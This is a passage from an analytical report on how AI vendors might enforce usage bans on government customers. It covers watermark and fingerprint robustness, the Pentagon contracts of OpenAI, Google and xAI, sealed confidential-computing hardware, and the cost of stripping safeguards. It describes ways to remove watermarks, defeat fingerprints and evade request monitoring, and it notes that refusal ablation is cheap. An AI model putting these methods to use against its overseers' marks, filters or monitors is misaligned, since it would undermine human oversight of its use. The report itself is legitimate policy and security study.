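Three schemes from about the past fourteen months do better than these, though none reliably survives fine-tuning. *OpenMarkX* (2025) reports that in a Llama 3 model fine-tuned on mathematics, its mark was still detectable in 43% of texts after 300 steps and in 17% after 1,500, with a 1% false-alarm rate. The best of the older marks fell to 8%.

*OpenStamp* (Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi, 2026) adds the mark to the model's final table of weights, which turns its internal activations into scores for each token. The added numbers determine which of a fixed set of green lists is used, based on the meaning of the text so far, so a paraphrase tends to get the same list as the original sentence. For each token, the detector divides the probability under the marked model by the probability under the unmarked one and takes the logarithm, then averages the results. For example, a token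 with a probability of 0.3 under the marked model and 0.2 under the unmarked one contributes log 1.5, or about 0.41.

Bakshi and colleagues found that OpenStamp detected nearly all 200-token texts from the unaltered model, and 79 to 91% after another model had paraphrased them. They also fine-tuned a watermarked Llama 2 model on a common set of instructions and answers. Detection stayed at 100% when the model continued news articles but was only 70% when it answered instructions, which is how an agency would mostly use it.

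OpenStamp did worse in an outside test. Shekhar, Samaraweera and Howard (2026), in *Watermark Evidence under Open-Weight LLM Modification*, put it into two models with 7 billion weights each and fine-tuned them on web text with LoRA adapters for 500 steps. Detection fell to 28.8% on one model and 11.6% on the other. They used texts of only 64 tokens, which are harder to detect, but they still detected 86 to 95% of equally short texts when they compressed or pruned the models instead. Most of the loss must therefore have come from the fine-tuning.

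The watermark that comes closest to what a vendor would need works on mixture-of-experts models. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) trained three secretly chosen experts to favour a secret list of words. To test a text, the vendor runs it through its own copy of the marked model, finds where the router would have used those three experts, and checks whether the next tokens are on the list unusually often. The vendor does not need to query the suspect's copy. Across eight models, the largest with 141 billion weights, this method caught 92.5% of 300-token texts with about 1% false alarms.

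The researchers then attacked two of the smaller models.

| Attack | OLMoE, 7 billion weights | DeepSeek, 16 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | 91.6% |
| Compression to 4 bits per weight | 89.5% | 86.4% |
| Training a different model on the marked model's text | 79.2% | 81.1% |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 1,000 steps | 60.4% | 65.5% |
| Paraphrasing by another model | 34.9% | 57.0% |

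Bypassing every expert that might carry the mark removed it completely but also lowered the models' average test scores by 5 to 6 points. Most of the drop in detection from fine-tuning came in the first 500 steps, after which detection levelled off, so this mark seems much more durable than the earlier ones. However, the inventors ran these attacks themselves, and nobody outside the team has published one yet.

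Both OpenStamp and the expert-based mark require the vendor to keep the unmarked weights private, because a customer who had both versions could subtract one from the other and see exactly what the vendor had added. A vendor therefore can't safely add either mark to a model whose unmarked weights are already public or have already been delivered to a customer.

### The impossibility argument

Improving the watermark may never be enough against a patient attacker. In *Watermarks in the Sand*, Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023) call a watermark strong if an attacker with realistic computing power can't erase it without making the output significantly worse. They prove that no strong watermark can exist if the attacker can judge whether a text is a good answer to the prompt and can make small random changes that often keep it good. Repeating these changes must also be able to turn any good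 answer into practically any other.

Under these assumptions, an attacker can start with a marked text, repeatedly rewrite short passages, and keep each new version that is as good as the old one. Eventually the text is close to a random choice from all the good answers, regardless of where it started. A detector that rarely gives false alarms can flag only a small share of good answers, so it will probably not flag this one. The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of how the watermark works. Zhang and colleagues used this method to remove three watermarks for language models, including the green-list mark, with only a small loss of quality.

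Zhang and colleagues' result, in which the attacker changes the text, is compatible with Christ and colleagues' proof, which covers attackers who change the model and have limited knowledge. Zhang and colleagues' assumptions are more plausible for some texts than others. If a prompt has only one good answer, the attacker has no other good answer to switch to, although such a text would hardly carry a watermark anyway. For a report of several pages, both assumptions seem reasonable, and Zhang and colleagues expect them to become easier to satisfy as models improve, since a good model can both judge and rewrite the text.

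The argument doesn't account for effort, and rewriting every document hundreds of times would be tedious. But an agency would need to do this only for texts it planned to release, and one paraphrase already removes much of the signal from some watermarks.

### Finding out whether there is a mark

A customer might want to know whether a model has a watermark before spending effort on it. *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks* (2024) describes a test for the green-list family that doesn't require the key. The tester repeatedly asks the model to choose a word from a short list, while varying the words just before the choice. An unwatermarked model may choose one word more often than another, but that preference shouldn't depend much on the preceding words. With a green-list watermark it does, because the preceding words determine which words the watermark favors.

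The test can mislead because, as *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), an audit of a commercial model, warns, some natural word preferences follow the context in the same way and "cannot be told apart from a watermark". It can also mislead when the model is nearly certain of its next word, because a watermark then has nothing to shift and tiny fluctuations look important. A state customer that holds the weights needs the test less than most, since it can fine-tune the model anyway.

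### Fingerprints

A fingerprint identifies a copy of a model rather than the text it writes. To make one kind, the vendor trains the model to answer a secret, meaningless string of words with an equally odd phrase. Anyone who later gets that phrase from a suspect chatbot has good evidence of where the model came from. Qi and colleagues showed how easy it is to plant such a trigger when they made GPT-3.5 misbehave only in response to a few secret words. Another kind is a pattern in the weights, which the vendor can check only by reading the file.

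If the vendor gives each customer a different fingerprint, it can also tell whose copy has leaked. This would help enforce a rule against passing the model on, such as to a contractor or an ally. The vendor could check the fingerprint by sending the secret prompts if the recipient ran the model as an online service, or by reading the pattern directly from the weights if somebody posted them for download.

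But customers with different fingerprints can find the marks by comparing their copies. Suppose the vendor marks one customer's copy by adding 0.01 to a certain weight and another's by subtracting 0.01. The two customers can spot the marked weight by comparing files, and they can remove the mark by averaging their copies. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* (2025) describes earlier schemes that use special codes to resist this kind of collusion, but says that existing marks in the weights are still vulnerable to it. A government could make the comparison by itself if two of its departments had each bought a copy.

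Sources disagree about how well patterns in the weights survive fine-tuning. *Copyright Protection for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, describes some as highly resistant to fine-tuning, pruning and compression. *Invariant-based Robust Weights Watermark for Large Language Models* lists fine-tuning among the attacks that earlier methods withstand poorly. Neither assessment is fully independent, because the survey largely repeats inventors' claims about their own schemes and the other paper promotes a competing scheme.

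A fingerprint that gives a set reply to a secret prompt probably survives routine fine-tuning better than a watermark does. Watermarks fade fastest on the kind of text used in the fine-tuning, and an agency that fine-tunes on its own paperwork is unlikely to include anything like the secret prompt. The customer also can't easily train away a reply it doesn't know about. But it could train a fresh model on the old model's answers to ordinary questions, which wouldn't expose the new model to the secret reply. In te Lintelo and colleagues' comparison of methods, this type of fingerprint survives theft of the weights but not this kind of copying.

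### Behind the air gap

All the tests in this chapter need either a text or a model that answers questions. On an air-gapped network, the vendor has neither. The vendor can't send a secret prompt to the model, so a fingerprint is useless unless the model leaves the network. (Hardware that proves which model is running is a different approach.) A watermark can help only if the agency publishes a text or someone leaks one.

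Mass surveillance produces very little text that anyone outside the agency would see. An analyst reads a summary of somebody's movements and files it on a classified network, where the watermark stays intact but the vendor can't check it. If a whistleblower leaked the summary, the leak itself would reveal the surveillance, and the watermark would add only the name of the model. That matters if the agency says it used another company's product, and it might strengthen the vendor's case under the contract. Watermarks are even less useful for autonomous weapons, since a model that selects targets may not write any text that leaves the system.

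Watermarks are best suited to enforcing the ban on disinformation campaigns, which Anthropic kept in its government policy, because propaganda is meant for other people to read. But the posts are short, and the expert-based mark was detectable in only 25 to 33% of 50-token texts. The vendor can do better by pooling posts that it believes come from the same source. With a green-list mark and γ = 0.5, a single 50-token post with 30 green tokens gives z = 1.4, which is too weak to identify the mark. Twenty such posts have 600 green tokens out of 1,000, which gives z = 6.3. But somebody first has to work out that the twenty posts belong together. If the vendor instead scanned 100,000 unrelated posts with a test that has a 1% false alarm rate, it would get about 1,000 false alarms.

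A positive result may also point to the wrong customer. If every copy of Claude used the same key, a marked post could have come from anyone with a subscription. The vendor would need a separate key for each government customer, but this conflicts with the state's interests because anyone who stole an agency's key could also recognise its writing. An intelligence service that writes under a false identity can't accept a hidden signature in its text, so it would have good reason to remove the mark even if it intended to respect the usage restrictions.

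Hiding the mark from the customer would be legally risky under the supply-chain law that the Pentagon used against Anthropic, because the D.C. Circuit didn't require a bad motive. A secret reply to a secret prompt differs from a backdoor only in its purpose, and a government's lawyers would surely call it one. If the vendor discloses the mark, the agency can ask for a copy without it or fine-tune the model until the mark fades. Ordinary fine-tuning does much the same thing by accident, so a leaked text with no watermark wouldn't show that the agency had removed one, or that another company's model had written the text.

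## Keeping the weights from the customer: OpenAI's cloud-only agreement and sealed hardware

Every safeguard inside a model weakens once the customer can read and change the weights. A vendor can avoid this by selling use of the model without giving the customer access to the weights. It can run the model itself, even on a classified network, or install a machine that the customer owns but can't open. OpenAI chose to run the model itself in the agreement it signed with the Pentagon on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth announced he was designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk.

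### The terms OpenAI announced

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three banned uses: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social-credit scoring. Anthropic had lost its own agreement by insisting on bans much like the first two. OpenAI claimed its deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified work, because other labs had loosened their models and relied mainly on usage policies. That description of other labs roughly fits what Anthropic has said about Claude Gov. OpenAI's deal relies on four arrangements governing where the model runs and who monitors it.

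| Term | What it is meant to prevent | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud only | The customer copying, fine-tuning or editing the model | Whoever administers the cloud keeps the weights unreadable to the customer |
| A safety stack that OpenAI runs and updates | Answers to banned requests, and breaches that nobody notices | OpenAI's software sees the prompts, and its updates reach the classified network |
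| Cleared OpenAI engineers and safety researchers "in the loop" | Misuse that the software misses | They see the relevant work and can act on it |
| No models on edge devices (computers in the field, such as those on drones) | A weapon carrying its own copy of the model | An autonomous weapon needs a copy on board |

The safety stack includes classifiers, which Built In's *Is OpenAI’s Pentagon Deal as Safe as it Sounds?* describes as small models that monitor a large one and may block some of its actions. An analyst can avoid a trained refusal by submitting intercepts one at a time, but monitoring software that keeps records could detect that the same office had submitted 50,000 Americans' location histories in a week.

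The edge-device term is weaker than it looks. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device. This is true of a drone that has lost its radio link, but a model in a data centre can help choose targets long before anyone launches a weapon. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that Claude was proposing targets in the Iran campaign through Palantir's Maven system on classified networks. A person may still approve each target, but the review can be cursory. *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal With the Department of Defense* (Laperruque, 2026) notes that operators of Israel's Lavender system spent less than a minute on each target the AI had generated.

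### What OpenAI can see

OpenAI says that it will run its own safety software, and that this will let it "independently verify that these red lines are not crossed". Anthropic has told the courts that it could not see prompts or run classifiers on the Pentagon's classified systems. Both companies may be right, because Anthropic delivered its model and left others to operate it.

Even so, OpenAI can probably see only a limited amount of what happens on a classified network. The logs are presumably classified, so only cleared employees could read them, and they could not freely describe a suspicious request to colleagues without clearances. The government grants those clearances and can withdraw them. The cloud providers and the Pentagon also tested each new version of Claude before allowing it onto the network, and a new OpenAI classifier might have to wait for similar checks.

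The contract might show how much OpenAI can see, but the relevant part is secret. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026) describes more than 400 pages of Pentagon AI contracts that The Intercept obtained through a freedom-of-information lawsuit. An amendment dated 27 February provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, including at combatant commands, and help government staff use the system. These engineers might notice misuse, but helping a customer is a different job from auditing it. The government completely blacked out the amendment's section headed "System Oversight".

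OpenAI also didn't specify in its announcement who can read the weight files. "Cloud" describes only where the model runs. If the government or one of its contractors administers the servers, the weights are only as secure as those administrators keep them. OpenAI doesn't apply the cloud-only rule to every government customer, since it had already sent o3's weights to Los Alamos.

### What "all lawful purposes" allows

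The text OpenAI published lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes" and then adds limits that mostly refer to existing law. For example, it bars the system from independently directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". Senator Elizabeth Warren points out in a letter to Hegseth (Warren, 2026) that no law prohibits the department from using lethal autonomous weapons in warfare. The main constraint is the department's own directive, which it can change.

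OpenAI says its contract refers to the laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes would not loosen it. But *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (2026) argues that the published clause only describes the current directive, so the permitted uses would change with it. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use* adds that contract law doesn't usually work the way OpenAI's national security lead said the company intended. The clause does cite the directive by its date, 25 January 2023, which supports OpenAI's reading. However, the date appears in a sentence about testing and not in the one about human control. An unpublished clause might fix the date for everything.

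OpenAI strengthened the surveillance terms within days. On 2 March, after public criticism, it announced an addition that forbids the Pentagon from using the system "intentionally" for domestic surveillance of Americans. The ban also covers deliberate tracking with personal data bought from commercial brokers, which was one of Anthropic's main worries. OpenAI reported that the Pentagon had agreed not to let its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, use the service without a new agreement.

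Laperruque objects to the words "intentionally" and "deliberate". The US Special Operations Command once bought location data from a Muslim prayer app with 98 million users. If 1% of them were American, the military got the movements of 980,000 Americans, and it could argue it hadn't intended to track any of them. Laperruque adds that the government has long defined "surveillance" as collecting data, which leaves out searching data it already has. Brad Carson, a former general counsel of the Army, doubted that the Pentagon would count it as surveillance if a model built dossiers on private citizens from existing databases. In The Intercept's *OpenAI on Surveillance and Autonomous Killings*, he called the terms "no guardrail at all". Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, but Laperruque independently reached a similar, more cautious view.

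These definitions matter even if OpenAI controls the safety stack, because the classifier's rules have to be based on them. If OpenAI adopted the Pentagon's definition of surveillance, its software could work perfectly and still allow an analyst to search purchased records for Americans who visited a particular website. Under a wider definition, the software would block that search even though the Pentagon considers it lawful.

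Tillipman, who teaches procurement law, asks which term would prevail in that case. The published text doesn't resolve this. In his January strategy memo, Hegseth told the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications". Tillipman thinks this phrase could cover technical filters as well as contract terms. In *A Tale of Three Contracts*, the blogger thezvi says both sides believe "all legal use" language would make it illegal to design a stack that intentionally refused lawful and otherwise safe requests. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over the stack, but the Pentagon might regard some uses of that discretion as a breach.

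Tillipman quotes Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, telling employees that good models would encourage the government to work with OpenAI "even if our safety stack annoys them". Altman also expected at least one competitor, probably xAI, to offer to do whatever the government wanted.

The Pentagon's position is odd too. It accused Anthropic of seeking an operational veto, though Anthropic couldn't access a deployed model, and then signed with OpenAI, which says it can update the filters while the model is in use. By that description, OpenAI has more power to interrupt a military operation than Anthropic had. Either the Pentagon trusts OpenAI not to use that power against lawful work, or OpenAI has less control than its announcement suggests. Tillipman's account fits the second explanation better. On this account, the government accepted OpenAI's terms because they remove the risk of a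 vendor disabling the model mid-operation and let the government interpret the limits.

Nobody outside can check this without the full contract. Katrina Mulligan, OpenAI's national security chief, promised a fuller explanation of the terms but later told a critic, "I do not agree that I'm obligated to share contract language with you." In July Warren asked Hegseth for the complete terms of the Pentagon's classified agreements with eight companies, which it had announced in May.

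### The "minimal refusal rates" document

Another way for a customer to get round a model's refusals is to have the developer supply a model that rarely refuses. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reports that one of the documents from the lawsuit, an updated contract labelled P00003, listed "OpenAI Mission Models" among the things OpenAI would test and refine for the Pentagon. The contract defined them as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates", but didn't specify which requests they should stop refusing.

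An OpenAI spokesperson said the document appeared to be an earlier Pentagon draft, that OpenAI had rejected the wording, and that the signed contract omits it. A Pentagon spokesperson said the phrase does not appear in any active contract with the company.

The government's handling of the document makes the denials harder to assess. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and nothing marked the document as a draft. Another document, signed by both parties on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to an expanded version P00003. When The Intercept asked about the clause, the Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon confirmed that the document was the signed version. Hours later, after the reporters had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the reporters to disregard the confirmation. Days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and promised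 the correct one, without giving a date. The Intercept had not received it by publication.

OpenAI may well be right, since government offices do release the wrong files, and two versions of a contract could carry the same number. The 27 February contract doesn't settle the matter, because the government blacked out all the text under the same Mission Models heading. (The Intercept is suing OpenAI over copyright.) Even by OpenAI's account, the Pentagon asked the vendor for a model that rarely refuses.

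A customer has good reasons to ask the vendor to change what the model refuses. Editing out the refusal direction takes little compute, but the customer needs readable weights, has to check for side effects and must repeat the work on every new version. The vendor can train the model to accept the new requests using its original data and methods, test the result and keep supporting it, all without giving the customer the weights. A ban on tampering doesn't prevent a change that the vendor agrees to make.

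Some loosening of refusals is reasonable. An air force may lawfully plan strikes and has little use for a model that won't discuss them, but ordinary ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise drone strikes. A vendor that makes the change itself can allow strike planning and still train the model to refuse help with a biological weapon, whereas refusal-direction ablation is much less selective. But "minimal refusal rates" sets a target for how often a model refuses, whatever the request, so a vendor that agreed to it would have trouble defending any particular refusal.

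### Google and xAI

Google reached its classified agreement in late April 2026. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) confirmed through a source that the agreement allows "all lawful use". The other known terms come from a report in The Information, a technology news site. The main one, quoted by 9to5Google, requires Google to help adjust its "AI safety settings and filters" whenever the government asks, which is nearly the opposite of OpenAI's claim to full discretion.

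The reported text also says the system shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But Tom's Hardware reports that the deal gives Google no right to "veto lawful government operational decision-making". Alex Turner, a Google DeepMind research scientist who had spent two months trying to prevent the deal, called the result "aspirational language with no legal restrictions", according to Fortune (2026). Google hasn't published the contract, so it isn't clear whether it could decline a particular adjustment. Even if Google runs every filter on its own computers, a duty to adjust them on request lets the government decide what they block.

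Less is known about xAI, which makes Grok and is now part of SpaceX. Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported in February that the company had accepted the "all lawful use" standard, but gave no terms on filters. The contract documents that The Intercept has for Google and xAI contain no oversight section, but this proves very little because it was still waiting for their classified-network agreements. Senator Warren's office (2026) cited reports that xAI may not have given Grok adequate safeguards, in which case the Pentagon would have had little to adjust.

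### How a sealed machine gets its key

Google's air-gapped version of Gemini relies on confidential computing, a technology companies usually buy to protect their data from the cloud provider whose machines they rent. Google uses it to keep the weights from a customer that may own the machine.

Because the machine must decrypt the weights to use them, the vendor has to make sure only approved software gets the key. A typical system does this in six steps.

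1. The vendor encrypts the weights and delivers the file. Anyone can copy it, but nobody can use it without the key.
2. As the machine starts, it measures each program before running it. It feeds the program through a hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short number that changes completely if anyone alters the file.
3. The processor signs a report of the result with a private key that the manufacturer built into the chip. This process is called attestation. The report also contains a temporary public key and a random number that the vendor's key server has just sent, which stops anyone from reusing an old report.
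4. The key server checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificate, checks the random number, and looks for the measurement on a list that the vendor has approved.
5. If everything matches, the server encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key and sends it to the machine. Only the approved program has the private key that can open it.
6. The program decrypts the weights inside protected memory, which the operating system and its administrators cannot read.

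The measurements form a chain:

mᵢ = H(mᵢ₋₁ ‖ pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the next program to start, H is the hash function, and ‖ means the machine joins the previous measurement to the program before hashing them. The final number therefore depends on every program in the chain and on their order. Suppose measurements had only four digits and the approved programs produced 7312. If an administrator replaced the filter with one that lets everything through, the result might be 0958, and the server would withhold the key. Real measurements have at least 256 bits, which allows at least 10⁷⁷ possible values, so nobody can expect to find a substitute program that produces the approved measurement by trial and error.

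The graphics processors that do most of the calculations must also prove their identity and settings. Otherwise, an approved program could send the decrypted weights to a chip that the owner can read.

An air gap complicates the fourth step because the machine can't contact a key server at the vendor's offices. The vendor could install a second sealed device on the site to check reports and release the key, or send an employee with it. If researchers discover that a type of chip is insecure, a local device will keep accepting reports from that chip until somebody brings it an updated list. A power cut wipes the weights from Google's newer version, and the site then needs either a fresh copy or an encrypted copy and access to the key.

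### What the seal protects

Fine-tuning requires a program that can read the weights, calculate the changes and save the result. A vendor can prevent it by leaving such programs off the approved list. If the customer installs one anyway, the measurement will change and the key server won't release the weights. Refusal-direction ablation fails for the same reason. The approved program must not accept outside adapters or let users alter the model's activations, since either would allow the customer to change the model without breaking the seal.

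The same method can keep filters in place. If the measurement covers both the program that produces answers and the program that checks them, the customer can't run the model without the filter, even with no connection to the vendor.

This would frustrate a customer with a legitimate need to fine-tune. The vendor could include an approved training program that fine-tunes the model on the agency's documents inside protected memory. It could mix in examples of refusals, test the model afterwards and discard any version that had begun to answer banned requests. The agency would get a model that could write in its report format, the vendor would not see the reports, and neither would have to trust the other with a readable copy of the weights.

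The seal doesn't stop misuse through ordinary prompts or jailbreaks. The customer can also collect the model's answers and use them to train another model that it controls, although that takes time and the copy may be worse. The filters will also become outdated. If the vendor finds a new jailbreak in June and the agency doesn't load the update, the jailbreak will still work in December.

Physical possession is a more basic weakness. Designers of confidential computing have mainly tried to protect against malicious software and dishonest administrators, but an owner can open the case and connect equipment to the circuits. In 2025, academic researchers published attacks that used physical access to break these protections on some Intel and AMD server chips. A vendor can add tamper sensors, inspect the machine regularly and replace chips with known weaknesses, but a state can buy several machines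 and practise on one that the vendor never inspects. It needs to succeed only once for each model to get a readable copy of the weights, which no later update can make secret again.

A state that can't break into the sealed hardware may still be able to order the vendor to hand over the key or approve a measurement for software without filters. It could also pressure the chip manufacturer, whose signing keys could be used to produce a false report that an unsealed machine is sealed. These powers are strongest over companies in the state's own territory. An American vendor can more easily refuse a foreign ministry than the Pentagon, which has threatened to use the Defense Production Act.

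A demand for source code is less dangerous than a demand for keys, and more reasonable. A military that installs a sealed machine on a secret network will want to know that the machine isn't spying on it. The vendor can let government engineers inspect the code, build the program themselves, and check that their build has the same measurement as the program on the machine. Inspection shows the customer exactly what the machine can refuse to do. It also reveals how the filters work, which may help somebody get past them, but it doesn't reveal the weights.

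### Licences that run out

A sealed machine can't send the vendor reports of misuse while it is offline, but the vendor could make the key expire after a limited period. The customer would then need a new licence to keep using the model. Before granting it, the vendor could ask for an agreed summary from the machine, such as how many requests the filters had blocked.

A customer can set back an ordinary clock on an isolated machine, so the licence might limit how many tokens the model generates instead of expiring on a set date. If an agency has 5,000 users who each generate 20,000 tokens a day, they generate 100 million a day in total, and a licence for 10 billion tokens would last 100 days. The machine would have to store the running total where the customer couldn't reset it. Otherwise, the customer could restore an old copy of the total and reuse tokens already spent.

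Researchers have proposed similar licences for chips, mostly to enforce export controls. *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the think tank Center for a New American Security, proposes a security module that would let an AI chip run only with approved software and, where required, a valid operating licence. The same year, James Petrie published a design for chips that would stop working without an up-to-date licence from a regulator. Manufacturers could add it by updating the chips' built-in software, so it might work on some existing hardware, but Petrie acknowledged that physical attacks could defeat it. Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees, a 2025 proposal, adds a tamper-resistant enclosure and a separate processor that checks how the customer uses the chip.

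Chip licences would have to be adapted to enforce a usage restriction, because they control how much computing the owner can do, while an AI vendor cares about what one model does. Tying the licence to the model's key would fit better, because the customer could keep using the hardware for other work. If the regulator that issues the licence belongs to the same government as the customer, the government can renew its own permission. A licence is more useful when an American company sells to a foreign ministry and the company or the US government controls the renewals.

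Militaries have reason to object to equipment that can refuse an order or expire during a war. The Pentagon raised a similar objection when it told a California judge that "Anthropic could attempt to disable" its technology, in a filing quoted by The News. Anthropic replied that it had no such ability, but a vendor that issued expiring licences would have it by design. The vendor could soften the objection with long licences, or with an emergency code that unlocks the machine and leaves a permanent record. A commander could use the code to override the restriction, so the vendor would be relying on someone checking the record later.

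Governments sometimes accept this kind of dependence. In 2006 Britain's defence procurement minister, Paul Drayson, told US senators that Britain would not buy the F-35 fighter without the technology to operate it on its own terms. In 2009 American officials said that no partner country would get the aircraft's source code, and Britain bought it anyway. But Britain had few alternatives to the F-35, while the Pentagon can choose from eight companies for its classified networks. A government that can download a good enough model has little reason to buy one in sealed hardware. One of the eight companies, Reflection, is a start-up that DW describes as building open-source models, though Warren noted in July that it had yet to release one.

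## What a state customer could strip out, and at what cost

A state customer with readable weights only has to defeat the safeguards that block the job it wants done, and for some jobs, nothing in the weights prevents them. The table compares five uses that developers commonly forbid, assuming the customer already has a readable copy of the model.

| Forbidden use | What the work needs | Safeguards that could apply | What removing them takes |
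|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic surveillance | Ordinary skills: reading, summarising, matching records | Contract terms; monitoring that counts requests; refusals if the purpose is visible | Often nothing beyond running the model without the monitor |
| Targeting and autonomous weapons | Mostly ordinary skills, plus very high reliability | Contract terms; refusals; keeping the model off weapons | A cheap edit for the refusals, then long testing for the reliability |
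| Propaganda | Ordinary skills: fluent writing in many voices | Contract terms; refusals; watermarks | A cheap edit for the refusals; an unmarked sampler, fine-tuning or paraphrasing for the watermark |
| Offensive cyber work | Specialist skills that overlap with ordinary programming | Refusals; classifiers; some data filtering | A cheap edit, no classifiers, and perhaps more training |
| Biological or chemical weapons | Specialist knowledge and laboratory skill | Refusals; classifiers; unlearning; data filtering | A cheap edit for refusals, a little retraining after unlearning, expert documents and much more training after filtering |

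Targeting covers two different jobs, choosing what to strike and steering the weapon in flight. To choose targets, a model reads reports, compares images with descriptions and ranks the results, much as an insurer's model might compare photographs of damaged roofs with the claims. Steering requires a small, fast program that works without a radio link. A large language model is poorly suited to that, so a state would probably use purpose-built software that no language-model vendor controls.

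Biological and chemical weapons are the only uses here that may require the customer to add a lot of knowledge to the model. A state with a weapons programme has the documents and experts to do this, but it also needs the model less.

### The bans that governments contest

Anthropic and the Pentagon fought over two bans, on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, and both cover work that relies largely on general skills. If other governments contest similar bans, vendors will be able to build mainly undisputed bans into a model.

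There is some reason to expect this, because most countries have joined treaties that outlaw biological and chemical weapons. A ministry therefore gains little by demanding the right to use a model for them, and a ministry with a secret programme would be unlikely to mention it in contract talks. Ministries demand freedom to do work they consider lawful. Most of that work is reading, sorting and writing, tasks that every customer needs a model for.

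But one dispute is weak evidence, and this one makes the pattern look stronger than it is, because Anthropic had offered to drop all its other restrictions and only these two were left to argue about. Offensive cyber work doesn't fit the pattern well either. Many governments do it and consider it lawful, yet an attempt to break into a network is often recognizable from the request, so a developer can train a model to refuse it.

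A government can deal with that kind of refusal by getting the vendor to lift it. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the UK AI Security Institute, describes tests of OpenAI's models on a simulated network with their cyber safeguards disabled. The models are closed, so OpenAI presumably arranged this. The tests were meant to measure a danger, which is a good reason for a vendor to agree, but they show that a government body may not need to remove safeguards itself.

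A model might also detect surveillance if its input included enough of the operation. An analyst who submits one conversation at a time gives the model little evidence, but agencies increasingly want agents, which are models that work through long tasks using files and software tools. An agent told to build a dossier on every resident of a city would have both the list of residents and the instructions. A vendor could train it to stop when given such a task, and this might work fairly often against an agency that uses the model as delivered.

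The model would have difficulty telling unlawful tasks from lawful ones, because police follow many of the same steps when they search for a missing child or carry out a court-approved investigation. It has to judge legal authority from what the customer writes in the prompt, and the customer can write anything. Wrongful refusals would also be a nuisance. If the model wrongly refused 0.5% of lawful tasks, an agency running 100,000 of them a day would see 500 fail. And a customer with the weights can remove this refusal as cheaply as any other.

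A more serious objection to the idea that safeguards are easy to strip is that tampering could make the model less reliable. Suppose an agent has to get 100 steps right to finish a job. If it gets each step right 99% of the time, it finishes 37% of its jobs. If tampering lowers that rate to 98.5%, it finishes 22%. Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so the actual loss would be smaller, but a drop that is barely noticeable on a test could still matter in a long operation.

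A customer that insists on removing the last few refusals may end up with a less competent model. When Hossain and colleagues raised the loss of general ability they allowed from 10% to 20%, the attacked models became even more harmful, and two small Qwen models changed the most.

This objection mostly doesn't apply to surveillance, though, because the customer doesn't need to alter a model that already complied. It applies better to cyber operations, which involve long chains of steps, and to weapons, since Anthropic doubted that even an unaltered Claude was reliable enough for them.

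### What the computing costs

The number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model is roughly

computing ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Active parameters are the weights that a model uses for each token. In a mixture-of-experts model, they are a small share of the total. Processing a token takes one multiplication and one addition per active weight. Working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more operations, so training takes about six operations per active weight for each token.

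O'Brien and colleagues retrained their filtered models on about 300 million tokens. With 40 billion active parameters, a plausible size for a large commercial model, the same amount of text would take

6 × (4 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁸) = 7.2 × 10¹⁹ operations

Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can do perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second in training. The run would take 180,000 seconds, or 50 hours, on one GPU. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports mid-October rental prices of $2.74 an hour in an index of actual transactions and a median of $3.53 in 36 advertised listings. The table applies both prices to this run, to a run on 1,000 times as much text, and to training a model from scratch on 20 trillion tokens.

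| Training text | Operations | GPU-hours | Cost at $2.74 | Cost at $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 million tokens | 7.2 × 10¹⁹ | 50 | $137 | $177 |
| 300 billion tokens | 7.2 × 10²² | 50,000 | $137,000 | $177,000 |
| 20 trillion tokens, from scratch | 4.8 × 10²⁴ | 3.3 million | $9.1 million | $11.8 million |

This arithmetic gives only the price of a training run of a certain length. It does not show that the run would restore anything. In O'Brien and colleagues' much smaller models, training on 300 million tokens restored only part of the missing knowledge, and a larger model might need more or less text.

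The assumed speed is also optimistic. O'Brien and colleagues' attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which implies roughly 10¹⁴ operations a second per GPU, a quarter of the assumed speed. At the slower speed, the shortest run would cost about $550 instead of $137, which is still trivial for a government.

GPU-hours also don't measure how many GPUs the customer needs at once. Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, has 3 trillion parameters (Franzen 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*). At two bytes each, they take up 6 terabytes. The customer would need 75 H100s, with 80 gigabytes of memory each, just to hold the model, even if it used them for less than an hour. Compressing the weights reduces that number. A small group might struggle to find that much hardware, but a state that runs the model for thousands of staff already has it.

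A customer is unlikely to need the 300-billion-token run. There probably isn't that much text on any weapons subject, so the customer would have to repeat documents many times or have another model write new ones. The last row is closer to an upper limit on the cost, since it covers training a new model with the missing documents put back. But it leaves out failed runs, experiments, and the knowledge of how to train a good model, which can't be rented the way computing time can.

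### People, data and secrecy

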